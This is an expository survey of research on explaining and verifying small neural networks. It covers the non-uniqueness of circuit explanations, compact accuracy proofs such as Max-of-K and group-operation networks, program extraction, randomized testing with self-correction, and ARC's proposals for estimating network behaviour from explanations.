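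Researchers have begun looking for the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that models with up to 1.4 billion parameters contain circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

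More computing power would not solve this problem. Whether a network is functionally equivalent to a specification has a definite answer, though finding it may take too long. But in the XOR network, an exhaustive search found thousands of explanations that passed every test. If P equalled NP, finding a smallest subcircuit for a given input would become tractable, but that would not help in choosing between two subcircuits of the same size. Choosing requires a stricter test or a reason to prefer one explanation.

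### When the map does the computing

Trained networks often spread a variable over many units that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new quantities, and match the algorithm's variables to those quantities. To intervene on a variable, they convert the activations, replace the matching quantity, convert the result back and run the rest of the network.

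This flexibility can make the test meaningless. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with four input bits. The task is to output 1 if the bits are equal in both pairs, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), or in neither. A natural two-step algorithm first computes s, which is 1 if x₁ = x₂, and t, which is 1 if x₃ = x₄, and then outputs 1 if s = t.

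Suppose a circuit computes s but not t. It computes the final answer y directly from all four bits, then copies y to the output. On the input 0001, s is 1 and y is 0. The algorithm has t = 0 on this input, so replacing s with 0 should change the output to 1. In the circuit, replacing s has no effect because the output depends only on y, so the circuit correctly fails the test.

An alignment map can make the circuit pass. One such map converts (s, y) into (s, t) by setting t to 1 if s = y and to 0 otherwise. On input 0001, it converts the state (1, 0) into s = 1, t = 0. Replacing s with 0 gives s = 0, t = 0. Converting back sets y to 1 because s and t are equal, so the circuit outputs 1, as the algorithm does. The outputs also match under every other intervention, but only because the map carries out the algorithm's last step.

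Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this works for almost any network and almost any algorithm for the same task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as with strings of text.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
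- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value of any variable from them. The third means that, after a replacement, the map can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires.

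Experiments show that training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues used a version of the pair-comparison task in which each item is a list of four real numbers. Linear maps aligned the two-step algorithm well with the early layers of a trained network but much less well with the third layer. Non-linear maps, which were small neural networks, aligned it almost perfectly with every layer. These maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

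Further experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with published weights. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size tested, even though those models could not do the task at all. A perfect score is therefore evidence that a model uses the algorithm only if the map is restricted in some way.

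In practice, the maps did not always reach high accuracy. For an algorithm that copies one of the items and then does all the comparing in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, perhaps because the maps were too small. In the language task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data.

### What a restriction on the map assumes

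Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, rules out the trick in the four-bit example. The output would then depend on whether a contribution from s plus one from t exceeds a threshold. A correct output requires this sum to be above the threshold for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and at or below it for (0, 1) and (1, 0). This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two.

Linear maps also gave more believable results on the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested. The linear maps' accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while a large non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate throughout.

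The restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, as directions or flat subspaces in the space of activations. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, the test can reject an algorithm that the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence non-linearly, using the size of the activations to record each symbol's position, but they knew of no confirmed case in a large pretrained language model. The test relies on the assumption of linear storage, so it cannot show whether that assumption is true. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

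### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Philosophers made a version of this argument long before neural networks were common. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, ordinary objects implement all sorts of computations. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also have the right causal structure between its parts. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if the map is unrestricted, and they conclude that causal abstraction alone is not enough to explain a network. On this view, if two algorithms pass the same tests, the claim that a network uses one and not the other has no support.

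Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They would call any causal abstraction an implementation, however strange the map, because a researcher can use it to control the network. But they think a strange map lacks explanatory value, because a good explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a child uses the two-step method to solve the pair-comparison task with shapes and faces, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. By this standard, the failure on unfamiliar names in the Pythia experiment would count against an explanation.

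Méloux and colleagues leave both options open. They note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation either.

Researchers who want a single explanation can apply stricter tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input bit and the network outputs A OR B. Either unit alone reproduces the output, so there are two minimal circuits of the same size. If A is set to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still outputs 0. If a circuit must also predict the effect of changing any single unit, only the circuit with both A and B passes. That circuit is larger than the other two, and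 stricter tests do not always leave just one explanation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends using separate groups of units for separate variables, checking the parts left out, and changing several variables at once, but notes that a sufficiently complicated map could still pass.

How much it matters which algorithm a network uses depends on the purpose of the claim. A guarantee about outputs can rest on any explanation that leads to a valid proof, as in the proofs for small networks that carry out group operations. Predictions about untested inputs or further training are riskier, because two explanations that fit all the existing tests may predict different results. A new experiment can then distinguish between them.

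## Proving accuracy bounds for small trained networks

Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any explanation of how it works, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the input. There are 64⁴ lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, or about 16.8 million, and about 1.3 × 10³⁶ lists of 20. A compact proof uses knowledge of the network's mechanism to cover many inputs at once. It usually loses some precision, so it gives a lower bound on accuracy instead of the exact figure.

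### Replacing enumeration with worst-case limits

Consider a simplified one-layer transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. Attention gives each number in the list a share, and the shares add up to 1. Each number then adds points to the 64 possible answers in proportion to its share. Suppose the weights satisfy three limits:

- Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share, relative to the others, by at least e^1.2, or about 3.3.
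- If the largest number had all the attention, the right answer would lead every other answer by at least 7 points.
- If a smaller number had all the attention, no wrong answer would lead the right one by more than 43 points.

The network is right on every list in which each number either equals the largest or is at least 3 below it. In the worst case, the largest number appears once and the other three are exactly 3 below it. The largest then gets e^3.6 ≈ 36.6 times as much attention as each of the others, or 36.6/39.6 ≈ 92.4% of the total. The right answer therefore leads every wrong one by at least 0.924 × 7 − 0.076 × 43, or about 3.2 points. If the other numbers were only 2 below, the same calculation would give a lower bound of −3.7, which doesn't show whether the network is right or wrong.

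The condition holds for 62⁴ + 2 = 14,776,338 lists, so the network's accuracy is at least 88.1%. Confirming the three limits requires reading 64 attention scores and a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 point values, instead of running the network 16.8 million times. For lists of 20 numbers, the check uses the same scores and table, but the required gap rises to 4 and the guaranteed accuracy falls to 38%.

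The proof fails to certify many lists that the network gets right. On the list 50, 49, 7, 3, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and 23% to 49. If each of these two numbers raises its own score over the other's by 22 points, the right answer wins by about 12. The proof cannot establish this because it uses only the worst values in the whole table, 7 and 43. A longer proof could certify the list by using the table's entries for 50 and 49.

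### Proofs for 151 trained networks

The numbers in this example are rounded from typical values in a real network, although that network's weights break each of the three limits in places. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced the method and tested it on this task, under the name Max-of-K. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers from different random starting weights. Each has a single attention head, no ReLU units and about 8,300 weights. Training used 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of all possible lists.

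The trained networks are right on 99.92% of lists on average. The average network fails on about 13,000 lists, so it does not compute the maximum function exactly, and a proof can at best establish that its accuracy is high.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem, proved by hand, that a certain program never outputs a number higher than the true accuracy of any network with this architecture. The second is the record of running that program on one particular network. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the bound uselessly low, but it can't make it false. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the second part.

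The "cubic" proof relies on the way attention combines numbers. The right answer's lead over a given wrong answer, multiplied by a suitable positive number, is a sum with one term per number in the list. Ignoring the small effect of position, suppose the network is right on the lists 9, 9, 50, 20 and 3, 3, 50, 20. Both sums are then positive, and their average is the sum for 9, 3, 50, 20, so the network is right on that list too. The last number must be the same in all three lists because the network computes its answer at the last position, and the attention scores could depend on the number there.

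The proof therefore only needs to check lists that contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose these three numbers, however long the lists are. The proof also assumes the least favourable order for each list.

Shorter proofs avoid going through triples. They group all numbers that are far enough below the largest, as in the simplified example, and assume the worst case for the group. The required gap is typically between 1 and 5. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of this idea, plus the cubic proof and brute force, for a total of 102 strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

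| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

Averaging doubles the sub-cubic bound by correcting a common source of looseness, which is minimizing terms separately when they depend on the same variable. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number y. The first is between 9 and 11 when y is large and between −1 and 1 when y is small. The second is 0 when y is large and 10 when y is small. The total is never below 9, but adding the two separate minimums gives −1, because they occur at different values of y. The first term averages 10 when y is large and 0 when y is small. Moving that average into the second term makes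 the second term always 10 and leaves a remainder that is never below −1, so adding the minimums gives the correct bound of 9. This works because the first term depends mostly on y, which someone has to learn about the network before using the method.

The advantage over brute force grows quickly with the length of the list. In the next table, the accuracies for lists of more than four numbers are estimates from samples, because nobody could run the networks on every list.

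| Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Guaranteed by cubic proof | Operations, cubic | Operations, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2⁴⁷ |
| 5 | 99.9% | 94.1% | 2²⁶ | 2⁵⁴ |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91.4% | 2²⁸ | 2⁸⁶ |
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 2²⁹ | 2¹⁴⁸ |

The cubic proof for lists of 20 numbers takes less than two minutes. Brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proofs also bound accuracy separately for each group of lists, so they can give a guarantee for users who expect some lists more often than others.

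A short proof can still take a lot of computation to find. The sub-cubic proofs use a table of the gaps required for different lists, and the simplest way to compute that table takes longer than brute force. A checker only has to confirm that the gaps work, so the table is like a certificate for an NP problem.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was the part of the network that their explanation does not cover. An attention score comes from multiplying four matrices. The shortest proofs avoid the full multiplication by splitting each matrix into a few strong patterns and a remainder, calculating the effect of the patterns, and bounding the effect of the remainders.

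The main pattern is very strong. It makes attention rise with the size of the number, and it is about 620 times as large as the next pattern in the table of attention scores. In one network that Gross and colleagues examined closely, the product of the four remainders changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 in the same units, so the remainders do little harm. But proving this without multiplying them out is difficult:

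| How the effect of the remainders is bounded | Bound |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and read off the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most that the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Multiply together the most that each can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Multiply together their overall sizes (root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 |

A bound of 43 allows an error of about six steps between neighbouring numbers, and a bound of 2,732 allows about 390 steps, although the numbers only go up to 63. The best shortcut gave a bound of 5.67. A version that needed even less computation gave 97 and lowered the average guaranteed accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6%.

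The bounds grow this fast because they have to allow for errors that all have the same sign. Each entry in the product of the four remainders is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If every term were randomly 1 or −1, the sum would typically be around 181 in absolute value, but a bound based only on the size of the terms has to allow for 32,768.

A proof that assumed the remainders were random noise would have underestimated the error, even though their entries look close to normally distributed. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries with random draws of the same kind, the largest difference was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher.

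These remainders are a form of the redundancy that ordinary training leaves behind. Ranking numbers by size needs only one direction in the network's 32-dimensional internal space, and the weights in the other 31 can take values that hardly affect the loss. A proof has to account for all of these weights, even though someone explaining the network can ignore them. Consistent with this, Gross and colleagues found that for proofs of the same type, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to a single pattern.

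They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better explanations alone will not fix the problem. One alternative is to estimate the typical effect of the errors, but this gives up the guarantee.

### Testing rival explanations with proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations that other researchers had proposed. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units. Given two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects, a network has to pick the permutation that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs.

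In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that the same networks instead use cosets, which are sets of related permutations, such as the 24 that move object 1 to position 2. In this account, a unit stays near 0 when the correct answer is in its set. Otherwise it can switch on and raise the scores of the permutations outside the set. With enough units, only the correct answer is raised every time a unit switches on.

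Wu and colleagues found that both descriptions were accurate but incomplete. The first treats the ReLU units as a black box. The second does not specify how strongly a unit responds when it is on, and many choices of weights that fit this description would give wrong answers.

Their own explanation is geometric. Rearranging four objects corresponds to rotating or reflecting a tetrahedron so that its corners change places, and five objects correspond to a similar shape with five corners in four dimensions. Each hidden unit is associated with an ordered pair of corners, so a complete set for the five-cornered shape has 25 units. If all the pairs are present and the units share a common direction in space, the scores have a symmetry which ensures that an idealised network that gives the right answer for one pair of permutations does so for every pair, with the same margin each time.

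The proof uses this symmetry in four steps:

1. Build the idealised network from the trained network's weights and the explanation.
2. Run it once to find the margin by which the right answer wins.
3. For each of the 14,400 pairs, bound how far the trained network's scores can differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

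For example, if the right answer wins by 10 points in the idealised network, and its margin in the trained network differs by at most 6, the trained network must also be right.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy, 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| Geometric explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The geometric proof's guarantees averaged 50.4%, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for about as many. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 networks did not fit the explanation, either because their units did not share a common direction or because some pairs of corners were missing. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 networks was 91.7%.

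The geometric proof takes modestly less time than brute force because the task is small. The saving would grow for larger groups, since for a fixed number of hidden units, brute force takes time proportional to the cube of the number of group elements, while the geometric proof takes time proportional to the square.

A tight bound from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation. Brute force also gives a tight bound, so a tight bound alone is not evidence about the mechanism. But a proof that runs the idealised network only once must rely on the symmetry, and would fail if the trained network were far from symmetric. A different explanation might still support an equally good proof.

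A poor bound is much weaker evidence against an explanation. The coset proof guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks, yet all of them had the property that Stander and colleagues described. A bound of 0% can mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that the proof based on it is looser than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions in the coset proof. Poor bounds from their own explanation, however, led to the discovery of networks that worked differently.

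Interventions were less useful here. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by changing parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results again favored it.

### Larger networks

Later work has tried to extend compact proofs to ReLU layers and to automate them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) returns to the networks that add numbers on a circle. Earlier accounts either gave a formula for what the ReLU layer computes without explaining how it does so, or relied on trying every input, which does not shorten a proof. According to Wu and colleagues, the units together perform numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. The error of such an estimate is easy to bound, so the check takes only linear time.

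All these proofs required people to study one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to express the activations in many layers as combinations of features from one shared list. The same procedure would work for any network with a crosscoder.

The proof bounds, layer by layer, how far the crosscoder's reconstruction can be from the real activations. If a layer magnifies differences by at most a factor of K, the error after that layer is at most K times the previous error plus any new error the layer introduces. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the bound compounds to 4 after four layers and 328 after eight.

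The paper applies the method to a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The bounds are informative within a single ReLU layer, but for the whole model they are too loose to guarantee anything. Part of the error arises because several features affect the same unit at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total effect on a unit. Adding a training penalty raised this share to 80% but also increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. According to the paper, the method is still not practical for large models.

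The largest Max-of-K networks with a useful guarantee over all inputs have about 12,600 weights, less than 1/2,000 as many as the story model. Hadad and colleagues' certificates apply to image classifiers, but each covers only images very close to a few examples.

### Extracting a program and checking it

One can try to turn a network into an ordinary program, which is easier to analyse, instead of bounding the network's errors directly. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for small recurrent networks with a method called MIPS. It searches for a small network that learns the task, then simplifies the network's weights and groups its internal states into clusters. If the states form a limited number of tight clusters, the network behaves like a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states according to its input. MIPS then looks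 for short formulas that describe these moves and writes them as Python code.

For binary addition, the internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry. The resulting program is the schoolbook method. At each step, the output bit is the exclusive or of the two input bits and the carry, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that recurrent networks had learned. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of the inputs and outputs, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS failed when noise blurred the clusters or when the network stored information in continuous values. For instance, it did not extract a program for the running maximum. Some extracted programs are also hard to read. The one that adds the last five numbers contains steps such as b − c − d − e +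 x + 480, which have no obvious connection to the task.

"Solved" here means the program got every test example right. The researchers also tested each network on batches of 65,536 examples. For addition, this covers at most about 6% of the 1,048,576 possible pairs of 10-bit strings.

Michaud and colleagues also translated the addition program into Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that it adds every pair of 10-bit numbers correctly. This proof covers only the program, so a guarantee for the network also needs a proof that the two are functionally equivalent.

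To prove equivalence, a checker could draw a small box around each of the four clusters and show that, for each of the four possible pairs of input bits, every state in a box moves into the box the program predicts. It would also have to check the starting state and show that all states in a box give the right output. The 16 checks on moves would then cover additions of any length, because a state that starts in a box can never leave the boxes. Because the network has only a few internal numbers, each check is a small verification problem. If noise makes the boxes overlap, the proof fails even if the network is correct.

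In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose basic operations match those of a transformer. They prove that an exact translation exists if the layers that rescale activations can be replaced by linear ones. But the exact program has a separate variable for each route that information can take through the network. With four attention heads per layer, it has 11 variables after one layer, 56 after two and 281 after three.

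To get a readable program, Huang and colleagues remove variables that have little effect and replace learned operations with simple standard ones. They accept the result if its predictions match the original network's on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short, recognisable programs for tasks such as copying a string, finding the most common symbol and matching brackets, but it worked only for networks that could handle inputs longer than those in their training data. The exact program is proven equivalent to the network but is too large to understand, while the short one can disagree with the network on up to 10% of inputs.

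Other tools can check programs of this kind. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents the first automatic method for deciding questions such as whether two programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting, accept the same inputs. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted version of their own language, with rounding, can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP. The two methods could therefore work together, but the 90% threshold would still allow the verified program to differ from the network.

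Gross and colleagues proved their theorems for exact real numbers but ran their checks with rounded numbers, and they left the difference to future work. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of mismatch by defining, running and verifying networks inside the proof-checking language Lean, so that the code and the theorem refer to the same definition of the network, including its rounding rules. This removes one source of error from a proof, but someone still has to supply an explanation of the network good enough to make the proof short.

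## Estimates that stop short of proof

A compact proof must allow for the worst combination of errors, so the performance it guarantees is often much lower than what the network achieves. Random testing works for networks of any size and doesn't require an explanation of how they work. But its conclusions hold only with high probability, and only for inputs like the ones tested.

### What random tests can establish

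Suppose a network is wrong on a fraction p of inputs. It passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and m independent tests with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). If p is larger than ln(1/δ)/m, that probability is below δ. So if the network passes all m tests, the tester can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/m.

For a million tests and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 4.6 errors per million inputs. The bound does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. The tester must draw the inputs after the network is final, because a supplier who knew them in advance could build a network that passes those tests and fails everywhere else.

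If a network is wrong on one of its 2^100 possible inputs, a million random tests will find the error with a probability of about 8 × 10^−25. Showing with 99% confidence that the error rate is below 2^−100 would take about 4.6 × 2^100 tests, more than trying every input once. Sampling therefore cannot establish functional equivalence when there are many possible inputs.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. An adder for 64-bit integers can pass almost every uniformly random test and still fail on the small numbers that people mostly add. If each input is at most K times as likely in use as in testing, the error rate in use is at most K times the error rate in testing. If people use only pairs of numbers below one billion, K is more than 10^20, so the resulting bound is useless.

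### Tests that use the algorithm's structure

For some functions, a tester can use relations between the values at different inputs. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced a test for linear functions, which satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. When the inputs are strings of bits and + is bitwise exclusive or, the linear functions with one output bit are the parities, each of which returns the exclusive or of a fixed selection of input bits.

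The test picks x and y at random, runs the network on x, y and x + y, and checks the equation. If the check fails with probability ε, then some parity agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

To see why, for each parity, let c be the share of inputs on which f agrees with it minus the share on which f disagrees. By a standard identity, the squares of these numbers add up to 1. The test passes with probability 1/2 plus half the sum of their cubes. That sum is at most the largest c, because each cube is at most the largest c times the corresponding square. If the test passes with probability 1 − ε, the largest c must therefore be at least 1 − 2ε, which means that f disagrees with that parity on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

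The same test works for numbers modulo N, with a slightly weaker bound. If the failure rate ε is below 2/9, some linear function agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of inputs. The limit of 2/9 is necessary, as shown by the function that rounds each number, modulo a large power of 3, to the nearest multiple of 3. It fails the test only when x and y are both rounded up or both rounded down, which happens 2/9 of the time, but no linear function agrees with it on more than a third of inputs.

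Once a network f is known to agree with a linear function L on all but a small fraction ε of inputs, a procedure called self-correction can find L(x) for any chosen x. It picks a uniformly random r and computes f(x + r) − f(r). The inputs x + r and r are each uniformly random, so the result equals L(x) with probability at least 1 − 2ε, even if the network is wrong on x. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

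This is of little use for addition, because a checker who can run the test can already add and could simply compare answers. It is more useful when the function is harder to compute than the operations in the test. Multiplication modulo N, for example, is linear in each factor, and for any r and s,

ab = (a − r)(b − s) + (a − r)s + r(b − s) + rs.

To multiply 12 by 34 modulo 100 with r = 50 and s = 81, the checker has the network compute 62 × 53, 62 × 81, 50 × 53 and 50 × 81. The outputs are 86, 22, 50 and 50, which add up to 208, or 8 modulo 100. This is correct, since 12 × 34 = 408. If r and s are uniformly random, so is each of the four pairs, whatever the original numbers. If the network is wrong on 4.6 pairs per million, each attempt fails with probability at most about 1.8 × 10^−5, and at least two of three attempts fail with probability at most about one in a billion.

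Sampling can miss a single bad input, and its estimate may not hold if the input distribution changes. Self-correction solves both problems because it gives the network only random inputs. The guarantee covers the network combined with the correction procedure, but the network alone may still be wrong on some inputs.

Several other simple algorithms have useful checks:

| Function | What to check | Can self-correction recover any value? |
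|---|---|---|
| Parity of selected bits | f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) | Yes |
| Multiplication modulo N | Linearity in each factor | Yes |
| Powers of a fixed number modulo a prime | f(x) · f(y) = f(x + y) | Yes |
| Polynomial of low degree over a large finite field | Values along a random line fit a polynomial of that degree | Yes |
| Product C of matrices A and B | A(Br) = Cr for a random vector r | Yes, over a finite field |
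| Sorting | The output is in order and contains the same items | Not by random shifts |
| Maximum | The output is one of the inputs, and no input is larger | Not by random shifts |

The checks for matrix products, sorting and the maximum apply to individual answers, so users can run them each time they use the network. They catch a wrong answer on any input, although the matrix check may need several random vectors. Self-correction does not work for sorting because shuffling a list changes only the order of its items, and a network that fails on a particular set of numbers may fail on it in every order.

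### Testing a few of the weights

These tests need only query access. In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Artur Czumaj and Christian Sohler study a checker that instead reads a small random sample of the weights. Their basic network takes n bits and has one hidden layer of ReLU units, no biases, and weights between −1 and 1. It outputs 1 if the final weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

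The tester must accept a network that computes the specified function, and reject one that is "(ε, δ)-far" from doing so, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. A network is (ε, δ)-far if bringing its error rate below δ would require changing more than a fraction ε of its weights. If the network is neither correct nor far from correct, the tester may give either answer.

For the constant function 0, the OR function and other nearly constant functions, the number of weights the tester must read depends on ε and δ but not on the size of the network. Czumaj and Sohler extend this result to networks with several hidden layers and outputs. The result depends on measuring errors over uniformly random inputs. If the tester must work for an arbitrary input distribution, even testing for the constant 0 takes a number of queries that grows with n. The proof uses two families of networks that any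 tester needs at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries to distinguish, where k is a parameter of the construction.

Deciding whether such a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, but a constant number of queries is enough for the tester because it does not have to answer the hard cases correctly. In the network f + g from the earlier hardness proof, for example, any errors come from the unit g, so setting g's outgoing weight to 0 removes them. One weight is a tiny fraction of a large network, so this network is not far from correct, and the tester may accept it whether or not the hidden formula is satisfiable.

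The definition is too lenient for many purposes, because a large network still counts as close to correct even if one bad weight makes it wrong on every input. Czumaj and Sohler also prove that every network of their basic type is close to computing either the constant 0 function or OR, which is 1 on every string except all zeros.

A calculation for a single unit with a million input bits suggests why. On random bits, the unit's weighted sum has a standard deviation of at most 500. Raising 1% of its weights from 0 to 1 increases the average sum by 5,000, so a small change to the weights can make the unit active on almost every input. The results show that local samples of weights can reveal something about a network's function, but they do not provide a way to test whether the network adds or sorts.

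### Estimating behaviour from an explanation

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wants to use a network's weights to get better estimates than sampling can provide. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an algorithm that takes a network and an explanation of the network's structure, and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. That average could be the network's accuracy or the probability of a dangerous output. The explanation would be written in a formal language, and could be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to read.

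For example, suppose a network raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the alarm has a probability of about 10^−18. Estimating the three separate probabilities takes roughly three million samples, while observing the alarm itself would take about 10^18.

Assuming independence can also produce wrong estimates. The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 on one-eighth of inputs. Treating its two halves as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is too low because both halves use x₂. An explanation that includes this shared input would correct the estimate.

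The Center's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every type of network has an estimator that can do at least as well as random sampling, if it is given a suitable explanation for each setting of the weights. Each explanation would be at most proportional in length to the weights. In the time needed for about m runs of the network, the estimator would have an expected squared error no larger than that of m random samples.

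An explanation could meet this requirement by stating the answer. To prevent this, the full version of the principle divides the input into two parts, c and x. The estimator must estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and its error is averaged over c. The explanation cannot depend on c, so it would have to describe structure that is useful for many values of c.

The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs the estimator tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs to behave like those 100.

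Even if an explanation exists, finding it could take too much computation. The Center therefore proposes a second version, in which an algorithm builds the explanation during training, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. Information about training may be essential because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can contain deviations that no efficient check can detect.

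Unlike a compact proof, such an estimate could be badly wrong for a particular network. The principle limits only the average error, and it remains a conjecture.

### Results for random networks

The Center started with networks whose weights are random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take one such network at a time and estimate its average output on normally distributed inputs without running it. ("MLP", or multilayer perceptron, means a plain layered network.)

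If the weighted sum entering a ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its weighted sum is again close to normal. An algorithm can therefore compute each layer's means, variances and covariances from those of the layer before.

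The small departures from a normal distribution still matter, so the algorithm measures them with higher-order statistics called cumulants. If it tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. This holds when ε² is at most on the order of 1/n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used ReLU networks.

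At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. In one experiment, the network's final layer computed whether a value exceeded 3, and the method had about as much computing time as it takes to run 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its relative error was under 30%. A set of 5,695 samples would contain such an event only about 1% of the time, so sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

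The Alignment Research Center then organised a public contest to find better methods for deep networks. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains the plan to start with random networks and then adapt the methods to each step of training. AIcrowd, the company running the contest, reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best entries in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. The first-phase networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The second phase, which closed to submissions in October 2026, used wider and shallower networks to make methods based on cumulants more competitive.

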